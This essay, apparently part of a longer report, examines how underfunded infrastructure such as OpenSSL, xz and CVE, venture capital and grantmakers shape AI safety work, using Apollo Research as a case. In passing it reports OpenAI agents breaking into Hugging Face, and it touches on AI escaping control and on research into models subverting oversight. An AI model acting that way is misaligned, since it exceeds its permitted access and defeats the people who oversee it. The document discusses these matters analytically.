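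After Heartbleed, about 200 people donated $9,000 in total in a week. The technology companies that relied on OpenSSL then contributed money through the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced the initiative 17 days after the disclosure. The Linux Foundation (2014) listed 17 corporate members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and promised to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. The fund had reached $5.4 million by the end of May, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). A year later, it had also paid for the OpenSSL team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

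At $200,000 a year each, the six developers Marquess wanted would have cost $1.2 million a year, or about $70,000 for each of those 17 companies. Any of the companies could easily have afforded to pay its share before Heartbleed, but none had to, because OpenSSL was free either way, and none could foresee what the lack of maintenance would cost.

### The attack on xz

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing data. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of the Linux operating system, used it. One unpaid engineer, Lasse Collin, maintained it.

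Someone using the name Jia Tan exploited this over several years, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024). In 2022 Jia Tan offered improvements to xz, and strangers began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. Collin's reply that June, quoted in research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, mentioned long-term mental health problems, called xz "an unpaid hobby project" and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

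Jia Tan did become a maintainer and hid a backdoor in the program. It would have let the attacker run any command on affected servers that accept remote logins. The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux by March 2024, when Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why logins had slowed slightly. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that volunteers quickly removed it, apparently before anyone had used it.

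OpenSSL's developers had too little time to find an accidental bug. The xz attacker gained trust by offering help that no company had paid for. A second paid maintainer might have made Collin less dependent on a stranger, but money alone would not have guaranteed that anyone noticed such a well-hidden attack. An employee of a company that used the software discovered it by luck.

### The CVE catalogue

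When someone finds a software flaw, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives it a number, so that everyone can tell they are talking about the same flaw. Security products use these numbers to show customers which flaws to fix. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue under contract to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE catalogue of software flaws would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the catalogue would then have stopped adding new flaws, and put the previous year's award at about $40 million. That is less than 0.02% of what Gartner expected the world to spend on security in 2025. The vendors whose products depended on the catalogue could have paid for it many times over, but they had no arrangement for doing so.

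At the last minute, the government agency CISA used an option in the contract, which was worth $57.8 million in all, to extend it for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*. Some members of the programme's board announced a nonprofit foundation that could take over. The European Union's cybersecurity agency later launched its own numbering system, and a security company, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of numbers in case the supply stopped.

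The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CVE used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now seems to have a protected place in it, though MITRE will not show the contract even to the programme's board. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into law. But *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA has had budget cuts and that some experts wonder whether another organisation should take over the programme.

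### OpenAI's help for those who cannot pay

A small town's water utility may badly need protection but have no money for it, and if attackers shut it down, the residents bear most of the harm. In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion of help to organisations like this. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says eligible organisations include water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. They get training, technical support, and cheap or free use of OpenAI's security models to find flaws in their systems and to write and test fixes.

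A calculation in Anderson's paper helps to explain why cheap testing could matter so much. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

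Now suppose AI lets both sides test a thousand times as much. The attacker finds about 1,000 bugs. The defender, with 10 billion hours, misses any given bug with a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, so the defender will usually have found every bug the attacker has. More testing on both sides therefore favours the defender in the long run, but only if somebody fixes all those bugs and every user installs the fixes. Henson and Collin did not have the time for that. AI has already contributed to the surge in reported flaws, according to Starks. A subsidy that mainly pays for finding more of them could therefore add to maintainers' work.

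The $1 billion is also not comparable with a grant of the same size, because much of it is access to OpenAI's own products, and the cost to OpenAI depends on how it values that access. If $1 billion of access cost $400 million to supply, the programme would be worth more to its users than it cost. OpenAI wants recipients to use up their access within six months, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applicants may receive nothing. Some recipients may become paying customers afterwards. A week later, OpenAI offered verified government bodies its standard security models at half price.

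OpenAI had other reasons to be generous. It was preparing to list its shares and was under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). These motives don't make the help less useful to a water utility, but a utility that relies on it will need another source of money if OpenAI's priorities change.

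### Three predictions for AI safety

If AI safety develops as security did, products will come after liability and rules, provided that someone can trace the harm to a company that is able to pay. Notification laws worked only because a leaked database has an owner. A similar law for accidents with AI agents would probably increase sales of monitors and activity logs. If the law exempted companies that had installed a certain kind of guardrail, as California exempted encrypted data, that guardrail would sell whether or not it was the best protection. Rules may also be slow to arrive. The card networks agreed on their standard about ten years after the first online shops opened.

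The history of OpenSSL, xz and CVE suggests that shared tools and resources will stay underfunded. In AI safety these include free testing software, public records of accidents, and methods that anyone can copy. This prediction holds if users get the benefit without paying and no single user gains enough to pay alone. It is weaker where a grantmaker or government has already agreed to fund the work. Coefficient Giving's yearly budget for AI safety is far larger than any OpenSSL's developers could have expected, so money for maintenance exists. But funders may prefer to pay for something new, as OpenSSL's customers did.

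Large vendors will probably absorb small ones, as they are already doing with guardrail startups. In Anderson's account of software markets, a company that already has many customers has an advantage because software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and switching is expensive. Consolidation also depends on customers being content to buy everything from one supplier. Evaluators have more to lose than monitoring vendors by giving up their independence, so evaluation should consolidate less, unless developers are the only customers and don't care about independence.

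### Where the comparison breaks down

Security companies learn from constant attacks, and ACM Queue described security as "a game you can win only by losing first". The CVE programme published more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026 by the middle of September, about 260 a day. A vendor whose product misses an attack usually hears about it, and so do its competitors. Heartbleed was unusually serious, but the companies that depended on OpenSSL survived it and had arranged funding in less than three weeks.

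If an AI system escaped human control and did irreversible harm, there might be nobody able to set up a fund afterwards. There might also be no smaller, similar failures beforehand. The market for protection against such an event would then lack both the buyers that cybersecurity gained from its disasters and the data that security vendors use to improve.

Milder AI failures provide some feedback. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led OpenAI to invite outside investigators. Cybersecurity has also had warnings about rare events, such as the xz backdoor, which volunteers removed before anyone is known to have used it. But people tend to pay for protection against the accident that has just happened. A long run of small, recoverable AI accidents would create a large market, but it would still lack protection designed for different kinds of failure.

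### Could AI safety reach security's share of spending?

Some advocates of commercial AI safety hope it could reach 5 to 10% of spending, the share of IT budgets often cited for security. Security's share depends on what counts as IT. Worldwide IT spending, including phones and telecommunications, is roughly $6 trillion a year, so the $247.5 billion spent on security is about 4% of the total. Surveys of companies' own IT budgets usually give a higher share because those budgets leave out much of the spending in the worldwide total.

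AI safety is much further behind. Gartner (2026) expects the market for securing AI to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, which is 68.7% more than in 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, or 0.14% of total AI spending if the total is $2 trillion, a plausible round number. Reaching 5% would take $100 billion, about 40% of what the world now spends on all computer security.

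The forecast for 2028 implies that the market will grow by about 60% that year. If it kept up that pace while AI spending grew by 20% a year, it would reach 5% of AI spending in about 2038. Few markets grow by 60% a year for a decade, so a 5% share looks unlikely without new rules or some very expensive accidents.

A broader definition of safety would give a larger share. Counting all of the training-data vendors' revenue, roughly $7 billion a year, would more than triple the 2026 figure, although most of that money pays for better products. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, by the research organisation Apart, had the same problem of definition when it compared $250 million a year for AI safety with $67 billion of investment in AI. A commenter asked whether the $67 billion already included a lot of work on reliability, security and alignment methods. The reply accepted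 the point and said that AI safety organisations were making too little use of commercial markets.

The share is also a poor guide to which work gets done. In 2014, companies and governments spent about $70 billion on security, yet OpenSSL had one full-time developer. If AI safety had a 5% share, almost all of it could likewise go to products that protect the buyer, leaving research on loss of control about as dependent on grants as it is now.

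## Which founders and researchers venture capital selects

Venture capital funds need companies that could become worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and founders who want to build one. These requirements rule out many people who could run a useful safety organisation. Funds would probably not have invested in a project as small as OpenSSL, for example, even if it had been a company selling shares.

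### What a $100 million fund needs

Suppose a fund has $100 million and aims to return three times that amount to its investors, a fairly ordinary target. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, which on average told their investors to expect 3.5 times their money.

The firms in the survey aimed to own 23% of each company on average. If a company later sells 20% of itself to new investors twice, the fund's share falls to 0.23 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 15%. For the fund to collect $300 million from stakes of 15%, its companies must sell for a total of $2 billion ($300 million / 0.15).

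One of those companies might be a sound evaluation firm that a larger business buys for $50 million. The fund would receive $7.5 million, or 2.5% of its target, so it would need 40 such sales to reach it. If the fund invested $4 million in each of 25 companies and each sold for $50 million, it would collect only $187.5 million.

About 55% of American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, according to *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014). Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of all the money returned. In a fund of 25 companies, 6% is one or two. If those one or two have to supply half of the $300 million, they must sell for about $1 billion between them. The fund doesn't know in advance which companies these will be, so it has to consider whether each one could grow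 that large. An evaluation firm with four possible customers almost certainly couldn't grow that large.

The fund also has reason to avoid a founder who would be happy with a small success. If the evaluation firm turned down the $50 million and expanded into software for ordinary businesses, it might have a 5% chance of becoming worth $2 billion and a 95% chance of collapse. The gamble is worth $100 million on average, twice the offer, and a fund with 24 other companies can afford to lose. But a founder who owns 30% would be giving up a certain $15 million for a 95% chance of nothing, and many sensible people would sell instead.

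Two kinds of investor can worry less about this. The first invests very early and at a low price. Entrepreneurs First, which brings together would-be founders and helps them find a co-founder, pays $125,000 for 8% of a company. After the same two later rounds it would own about 5%, and a $50 million sale would bring it about $2.6 million, or 20 times its money. But a company that needs more money must still persuade a larger fund.

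The other is an investor who cares about safety as well as profit. Juniper Ventures and Lionheart Ventures look for companies that make AI safer, and Halcyon Futures both makes grants and invests. If the backers of a $100 million fund only wanted their money back, its companies would need to sell for a combined $670 million or so instead of $2 billion, which would still take more than 13 sales at $50 million each.

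### How investors choose among founders

For every company it backs, the average firm in the survey considers about 100, meets the managers of 28 and discusses ten among its partners. It investigates about five closely and makes an offer to one or two.

Most companies that receive venture capital reach the investor through someone the investor knows. Professional contacts supply 31% of completed investments, other investors 20% and companies already in the fund 8%. Investors find another 28% themselves, and founders who contact the investor without an introduction account for 10%. The success rate of these founders can't be calculated from the survey, which doesn't give the number who get in touch. A safety researcher who knows every grantmaker in the field but no venture capitalists therefore starts at a disadvantage.

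The team was the most important factor for 47% of venture capital firms, and for 53% of those that invest only at an early stage. Another 37% of all firms put a feature of the business first, such as the product or the market. Investors most often said they look for ability in a team, followed by industry experience, passion, experience starting companies, and teamwork. In interviews, many said they cultivated particular entrepreneurs, often people they had backed before.

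These judgments are often informal. Almost half of the early-stage firms said they often make gut decisions, and 31% don't forecast a company's cash flows at all. At one large, successful firm, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores partners gave companies when they first invested and the eventual returns. The scores cover only companies the firm chose, so it may still be good at rejecting hopeless ones. But investors seem to have little idea which of the founders who get that far will do best, so familiarity could easily influence the choice.

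The survey records what investors say they value, which may differ from what they reward. Gompers and colleagues found most of their respondents through business schools and professional associations, and thought the sample might lean towards successful firms. The answers are also about ten years old, given between November 2015 and March 2016 according to NBER's research summary, *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016).

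### Ideas that a cheap experiment can test

Venture capital also selects people whose ideas can be tested before the full investment is made. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its average payoff is $100, so it isn't worth funding. But suppose an experiment has a one-in-ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. An investor who spends the $110 only after a good result gets an average payoff of $1,000, a gain of $890. Since the good result comes only a tenth of the time, the experiment is worth up to $89. The project's overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor can now avoid spending the $110 when the result is bad.

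A guardrail startup can test its filter by giving it to three customers for a month and counting the mistakes. A founder whose company is developing a way to detect hidden goals in future AI systems has no equivalent test. Even after the company has done two years of good research, an investor might know little more about whether the method will work on those systems or whether anyone will buy it.

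This preference has grown stronger as testing a software idea has become cheaper. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that investors responded by giving a little money to more startups and abandoning more of them. Complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share of investment. For example, venture capitalists briefly invested heavily in solar power and biofuels, then largely withdrew after learning how much it cost to prove that a plant worked.

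Lerner and Nanda similarly argue in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020) that venture capital suits only a narrow band of technologies, and that a fairly small number of investors decide where much of the money goes. If those investors share a background and contacts, a founder whom one of them overlooks may not do much better with another.

AI safety fits the band better than solar power does, because most of it is software. The areas that don't fit are largely those that already lack customers, such as alignment theory. Someone who wants to spend ten years on corrigibility fails the investors' tests for both market size and early results.

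### Programmes for safety founders

Several programmes try to prepare people from AI safety for these investors or to interest experienced founders in safety. Some focus more closely on safety than others.

In 2024 Clifford, the co-founder and chair of Entrepreneurs First, ran a programme there called def/acc ("defensive acceleration") for founders who wanted to help a future with powerful AI go well. Entrepreneurs First's *Introducing def/acc at EF* also mentions pandemic detection and vaccines, so not every company from the programme would count as an AI safety company. Under Entrepreneurs First's general terms, which may differ from def/acc's, founders first receive a grant without giving up shares. After 12 weeks a committee decides whether to invest, up to a total of $250,000.

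BlueDot Impact has run its Incubator Week three times. One graduate of the first, Lysander Mawby, helped run the next two and is now building a safety company. At least four startups have also come out of BlueDot's course on AI strategy. These numbers show that people are founding companies, but they don't show how many of those companies have found customers.

The venture capital firm Fifty Years runs a programme called 5050 that helps scientists and engineers become founders. Seldon Lab is an accelerator that gives young companies short, intensive support and concentrates on risks from highly capable AI.

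Catalyze Impact gives the clearest view of who joins. Eleven organisations took part in its London programme in the winter of 2024–25, and several had already raised some money through the programme's network of funders. Their founders could choose any legal form. At least three of the organisations were companies, but seven were nonprofits or expected to become one, so many people who want to work on safety don't choose to sell equity even when they can.

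### Eric Ho and some contrasting founders

Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, came to AI safety from business. Ho co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million and had about a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers, and left in 2023 out of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. After months of looking for ways to help, Ho published a list of ideas for safety companies, including red-teaming services and monitoring software, and then started Goodfire.

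Ho resembles the founder that the surveyed investors described. He had already raised venture capital, hired a team and sold software to large companies. One of his co-founders, Tom McGrath, had the scientific record that Ho lacked, having done interpretability research at Google DeepMind. A single case can't show which of these qualifications mattered most to Goodfire's investors, and they may have cared more about the market than about either founder.

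The founders in Catalyze Impact's programme took different routes:

| Founder | Earlier work | Organisation's aim | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacques Thibodeau | AI safety research | Automate safety research | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 |
| Jonathan Happel (TamperSec) | Product development, hardware security | Detect tampering with AI hardware | Company | up to $2 million |
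| Jai Dhyani (Luthien) | Engineering at a large technology company | Make AI control methods ready for everyday use | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Diogo Cruz (Anchor Research) | AI safety research | Test agents that run for days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–200,000 |

A founder's background doesn't determine the legal form they choose. Thibodeau, the researcher, chose a company because it might grow faster, while Dhyani, the engineer, chose a nonprofit. The legal form also doesn't strictly determine where the money comes from. Thibodeau would accept either donations or investment, and TamperSec had support from both def/acc and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

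These four examples are not a representative sample. Catalyze Impact, rather than venture capitalists, chose them, and its list describes their early plans. It doesn't show how they fared later or what happened to applicants the programme rejected.

### People whom grantmakers trust

Grantmakers also rely on personal judgment, but they look for different things. In the comments on Carol's guide for founders, an employee of Longview Philanthropy, speaking personally, listed how well people think and argue, their character, their track record, and what other trusted people think of them. How much applicants earn is close to irrelevant.

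A grantmaker can support someone whom no venture fund would consider. It can give a theorist $150,000 for a year without the promise of a large company, and it can fund a good small evaluation organisation without requiring it to grow. Well-known researchers can raise a great deal of money, as Geoffrey Irving did for Resolution after doing alignment research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

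The last of those four criteria is hard for newcomers to meet. If trusted people vouch mainly for people they already know, a capable engineer from outside the field may need a year of unpaid projects or fellowships before anyone can recommend them. Ho might have found it easier to raise $5 million from investors than to get a research grant of $200,000, though that would be little evidence of which was the better use of Ho's time.

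Carol argues that this system can't grow fast enough, because the number of trusted grantmakers won't increase a hundredfold even if money for AI safety does. Austin Chen of Manifund adds that grantmakers often wait for each other, wondering why no one else has funded a project, while investors compete to get into a promising company. The Longview employee replies that waiting should matter less when funders have more money than good projects, and that this may be an unusually good time to start an ambitious nonprofit.

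Venture capital is also short of judges. The firms in Gompers and colleagues' survey spend an average of 118 hours investigating each company they back, and the typical firm makes only about four investments a year. Equity can grow faster mainly because there are so many firms. The United States already had 462 active ones in 2010, according to Kerr and colleagues. The large number of firms helps safety founders less than you might expect, because all the firms are looking for large markets.

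Chen also wants successful founders to have their own money to invest in the next generation, as they do in the technology industry. Some grantmakers imitate this by giving experienced people a budget to hand out, a practice called regranting. The Longview employee thinks regranting has often disappointed because doing it well takes perhaps a day a week, and the people with the best records have the least time.

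### Paying people in shares

A startup can offer its staff equity, which BlueDot Impact considers extremely useful for attracting technical talent. A researcher who could earn $200,000 a year at a nonprofit might instead accept $150,000 from a startup, plus 1% of its shares. If two later funding rounds reduce that 1% to 0.64% and the company sells for $1.25 billion after four years, the shares are worth $8 million. If it sells for $50 million, they are worth $320,000, only $120,000 more than the salary the researcher gave up.

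The researcher could also get nothing from a $50 million sale. Venture capitalists usually insist on a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If investors had put in $60 million on those terms, they would take the entire price. The preference is one of the terms the surveyed firms were least willing to negotiate. They were also fairly inflexible about vesting, under which people who leave early lose some of their shares.

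Equity therefore appeals to people who can afford the risk and believe the company will become very large, and less to those who have a family to support or doubt that safety products will sell. These preferences have little to do with research ability, but they affect which researchers a startup can hire.

Some researchers will accept less money for more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern compared the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received. Comparing salaries between people would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and freedom to do their own research. The jobs that allowed more science paid less, even among jobs outside universities. A 1999 version of the study put the difference at about 25%.

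At that rate, a researcher who would take a $200,000 job with assigned tasks would accept $150,000 for one with the freedom to choose questions and publish the answers. An organisation that offers this freedom can hire more researchers on the same budget. A startup that doesn't must make up the difference in cash or shares, and will tend to attract people who care least about this freedom. Grant-funded organisations therefore have an advantage in hiring the researchers who most want to pursue their own questions, though a safety startup could win some of them over by letting them publish.

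The 25% may not apply to AI. Stern studied biologists in the 1990s, and a safety researcher today may have an offer from a frontier developer worth several times a nonprofit salary. Stern's result also describes a preference for doing science, which differs somewhat from wanting to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who wouldn't give up $50,000 a year for freedom might give up far more for work that seems likely to prevent one.

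### Do startups add people to the field?

BlueDot Impact assumes, without showing, that safety companies bring new people into the field. The companies may instead hire mostly from nonprofits. Some were nonprofits themselves, including Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes AI research tools. A nonprofit that becomes a company doesn't add anyone to the field by changing its legal form, although it may be able to hire more people afterwards.

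Counting people can also mislead about how much safety research the field gains. A startup might hire ten people, six from ordinary software companies and four from nonprofits where they did safety research full-time. If the ten spend 30% of their time on safety research and the rest on the product, they do as much research as three full-time researchers. The field gains six people but loses the equivalent of one full-time researcher. If the nonprofits can replace three of the four with equally good newcomers, the field instead gains the equivalent of two. The result depends mostly on how hard researchers are to replace, and the field is already short of them.

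Startups can also attract people who would never have applied for a grant. BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon* invited people in AI safety to consider how much a project can achieve as well as whether its direction is right, and presented startups as a way to attract talent and capital. Ho added to the field, since recruiting software has plenty of founders and Ho had not worked in safety before. But Dhyani also came from the technology industry, and joined the field by founding a nonprofit.

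Neither BlueDot's essay nor Catalyze Impact's list records where safety companies' employees came from or what they would otherwise have done. The companies could find out fairly easily by asking each new employee about their last job and their next-best offer. Until someone collects those answers, the claim that equity enlarges the field rests mainly on individual cases like Ho's.

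## How research agendas shift under equity and under grants

Founders choose a company's first research questions, but customers and investors influence the later ones. The agenda usually changes gradually, and each decision can look sensible.

### How an agenda drifts

A hypothetical company has 20 researchers in five teams of four. Four teams test AI models for hidden goals, and the fifth builds training environments for AI agents. Each team costs $1 million a year and brings in $1.2 million if it tests models or $3 million if it builds environments.

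1. A customer asks for something adjacent. A developer that buys the safety tests also wants more environments, which take similar skills to build.
2. The new work earns more. A team makes a profit of $2 million a year on environments and $200,000 on safety tests.
3. Managers reassign staff. Two safety teams move to environments, and yearly revenue rises from $7.8 million to $11.4 million.
4. Investors price the next funding round on the new revenue. At ten times revenue, roughly the ratio for Snorkel AI, the company is worth $114 million instead of $78 million.
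5. The company spends the investors' money on the growth it promised them. It hires five more teams, all for environments.

The company went from 16 safety researchers out of 20 to eight out of 40, although nobody decided to give up safety. Moving the two teams back would cut revenue by $3.6 million, and the new investors would object. Some of the new employees may also have no interest in safety tests.

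Hobbhahn (2026), in *The case for AGI safety products*, calls this "getting pulled sideways". Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research and thinks some products can both make money and make highly capable AI safer, but gives three examples of how such a company could go wrong:

- It sells safety tests to developers, who also want capability tests and training environments and pay more for them.
- It builds safety monitors, then finds that customers will pay more to use them for analysing what their agents are capable of.
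- It builds safety tools for developers, finds that there are too few developers to support it, and turns to products for ordinary businesses that may do little for the safety of future systems.

These are warnings about what could happen. The demand behind the first one certainly exists, since developers already buy environments from training-data vendors.

Hobbhahn also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own. Someone can argue that almost any decision that trades safety for profit will help safety in the long run. For example, selling environments might help the company grow and increase its safety budget, or building monitors for ordinary failures might teach it to build better monitors in general. Hobbhahn thinks both arguments can be true, but that it is very hard to tell when they are.

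The first argument is quite plausible for the invented company. Moving two teams raises its yearly profit by $3.6 million, and eight replacement safety researchers would cost only $2 million. Because it is easy to check later whether the company hired them, a founder who makes this argument could commit, before signing the contract, to hiring a set number of safety researchers by a set date.

A reader of Hobbhahn's essay thought founders worry too much about moving away from safety work. Many successful startups change direction before they find something that sells, so a founder could build whatever sells first and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. That could work, but by then the company will also have investors and employees who joined for the first product.

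Hobbhahn would prefer founders to find out whether they can sell their research before they choose a legal form. A funder could pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become an investment if the research could sell and a donation if it couldn't.

Documented cases are harder to find than warnings. Scale AI shifted some effort from labelling data to applications for large companies and government agencies, which looks like Hobbhahn's third example. But Scale was never mainly a safety company, and it had just lost several developers as customers. Critics of safety companies often cite Anthropic, which began with a focus on safety and now trains some of the most capable models. Yet Anthropic also wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, so its products are a poor guide to its whole research agenda.

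### Apollo Research before and after its conversion

Apollo is a more useful case because it described its agenda before and after it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. As a nonprofit, Apollo Research (2024) had an evaluations team, an interpretability team and a small governance team. The evaluations team tested models for the abilities they would need to scheme. The interpretability team had published three papers and was starting to look for signs of deception inside models.

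With the conversion, Apollo Research set up a separate product team to monitor and control coding agents, which led to Watcher. Donors would continue to help fund its governance work and some of its research. Developers pay for evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, refuses any fee that depends on the results, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Under these norms, OpenAI cannot become a shareholder while Apollo is testing its models, but it can still be an important customer.

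Apollo raised money for the product in a seed round, an early sale of shares. Fifty Years, the firm behind the 5050 programme for scientists, led the round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund and three individuals, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. They offered more than Apollo wanted to take. Apollo did not announce the amount.

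At least two of these investors care about more than profit. Juniper looks for companies that make AI safer, and Macroscopic also makes grants, which Manifund expects to reach $100 million in 2026. They may be happy to own part of a company with an unprofitable research team. If Apollo later needs a much larger funding round, it will probably also have to persuade ordinary venture funds, which are likely to care most about Watcher's sales.

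Two of the six seats on a future board will go to "mission directors", who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission first. They could not outvote the other four directors.

The new company also bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price an outside firm had assessed. The nonprofit might spend its remaining money on the science of scheming, the governance of loss of control, and building the field of evaluations. So donors paid for some of the research behind the company, and the sale returned part of that research's value to a charitable purpose.

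Four months after the conversion, Apollo put basic research on how scheming arises in future systems ahead of evaluations, even though developers already pay for evaluations. This shift runs opposite to the ones in Hobbhahn's examples. Perhaps the product team takes some of the pressure to earn money off the researchers. It may also be too early to see drift, because the pressure is strongest when a company has to raise its next funding round.

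Hiring may show early signs of a shift in research agenda. In the same update, Apollo Research highlighted six roles at its San Francisco office: two in monitoring, two in general software engineering, one in evaluations and one in the science of scheming. Six job advertisements are weak evidence, but repeating the count in two years would be more informative.

Access can also change an agenda. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for the team now working inside OpenAI:

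- Does training give models a reason to subvert the methods that keep them under control?
- Can tests bring out this behaviour?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
- Could anyone detect the reasoning behind it?

In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). A grant-funded team would have had the same problem.

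### Cancer drugs that take a long time to test

A company may also avoid slow research even when no customer is asking for other work. This is hard to prove because projects that never start leave no record, but *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) studies it using cancer drugs.

A drug company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. This takes much more time when most patients would survive for ten years without the drug than when most would die within a year. A company paid for a three-year trial in advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer.

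Budish and colleagues matched survival records with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011:

| Patients | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | very few (no exact figure) | more than 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant parts of the body | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | about 50% | about 10,000 |
| Cancer has not spread | about 70% | about 6,000 |
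| No cancer yet (prevention) | not applicable | fewer than 500 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Differences in the number of patients did not explain the pattern, but it might arise because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat or because patients want new drugs for them less.

To check this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. For these blood cancers, regulators accept surrogate endpoints, such as blood-cell counts, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Blood cancers with high survival rates did not have fewer trials than deadlier ones. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had on average a little over twice as many trials as other cancers. The difference almost disappeared for the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little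 time, so it is unlikely that blood cancers have more trials simply because they are easier to study.

Patients seem to have benefited too. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers it improved mostly among the deadliest.

A government would also prefer quick results, other things being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private trials. For each ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6%, and the number of private ones fell by a further 4.4%. Essentially all of the about 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted longer than 20 years had public funding.

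The paper gives two possible reasons for the additional fall. An American patent lasts 20 years, and the clock usually starts when a company invents a drug, long before it can sell it. Companies may also be more impatient than society as a whole. In a simple version of the model, the company has the market to itself for this share of the drug's useful life:

1 − δ^(20 − t)

Here t is the number of years between the patent and the first sale, and δ is the value today of a $1 benefit next year. The formula assumes that the drug stays useful forever and that competitors copy it as soon as the patent ends. If δ is 0.95, the company gets 58% of the drug's value-weighted life when the drug takes three years to reach the market, and 10% when it takes 18 years. If the company discounts the future by a further 5% a year, these shares fall to 36% and 4%.

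Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. Valued at $100,000 a year, that is $89 billion. The estimate includes losses from research that governments also put off, so companies' bias accounts for only part of it. The study also cannot separate the effect of patents from that of impatience.

### Slow research in AI safety

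The patent explanation applies poorly to AI safety. Many safety products are software that a company can sell within months, and nobody can patent a theorem about corrigibility. The 4.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of the size of any bias in AI safety. Impatience could still matter, because a startup has to show progress before its money runs out.

No regulator makes a safety startup prove that its product works before selling it. A drug company facing an 18-year trial may abandon the drug, but a startup with a detector for hidden goals can sell it now without finding out whether it works on future systems. In AI safety, impatience may therefore lead to badly tested products as well as to products that are never developed.

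Surrogate endpoints are the most useful part of the comparison. AI researchers cannot yet observe how far more capable systems will behave, so they use stand-ins, such as whether a method can find a goal that someone planted in a current model. A good stand-in would let both companies and grantmakers learn within months whether a method was promising, but a bad one can attract a lot of research without helping anybody. Budish and colleagues give the example of PSA, a protein whose level rises with the extent of prostate cancer, where it was unclear whether a drug that lowered PSA would help patients live longer.

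Someone also has to pay to test whether a stand-in is reliable. Heidi Williams, an economist and co-author of the study, said in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* that no single company wants to provide all the evidence, because every company can use the result. Checking whether a deception test predicts anything about later models has the same problem, so it is a good use of grant money even where companies sell tests.

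### How grantmakers move an agenda

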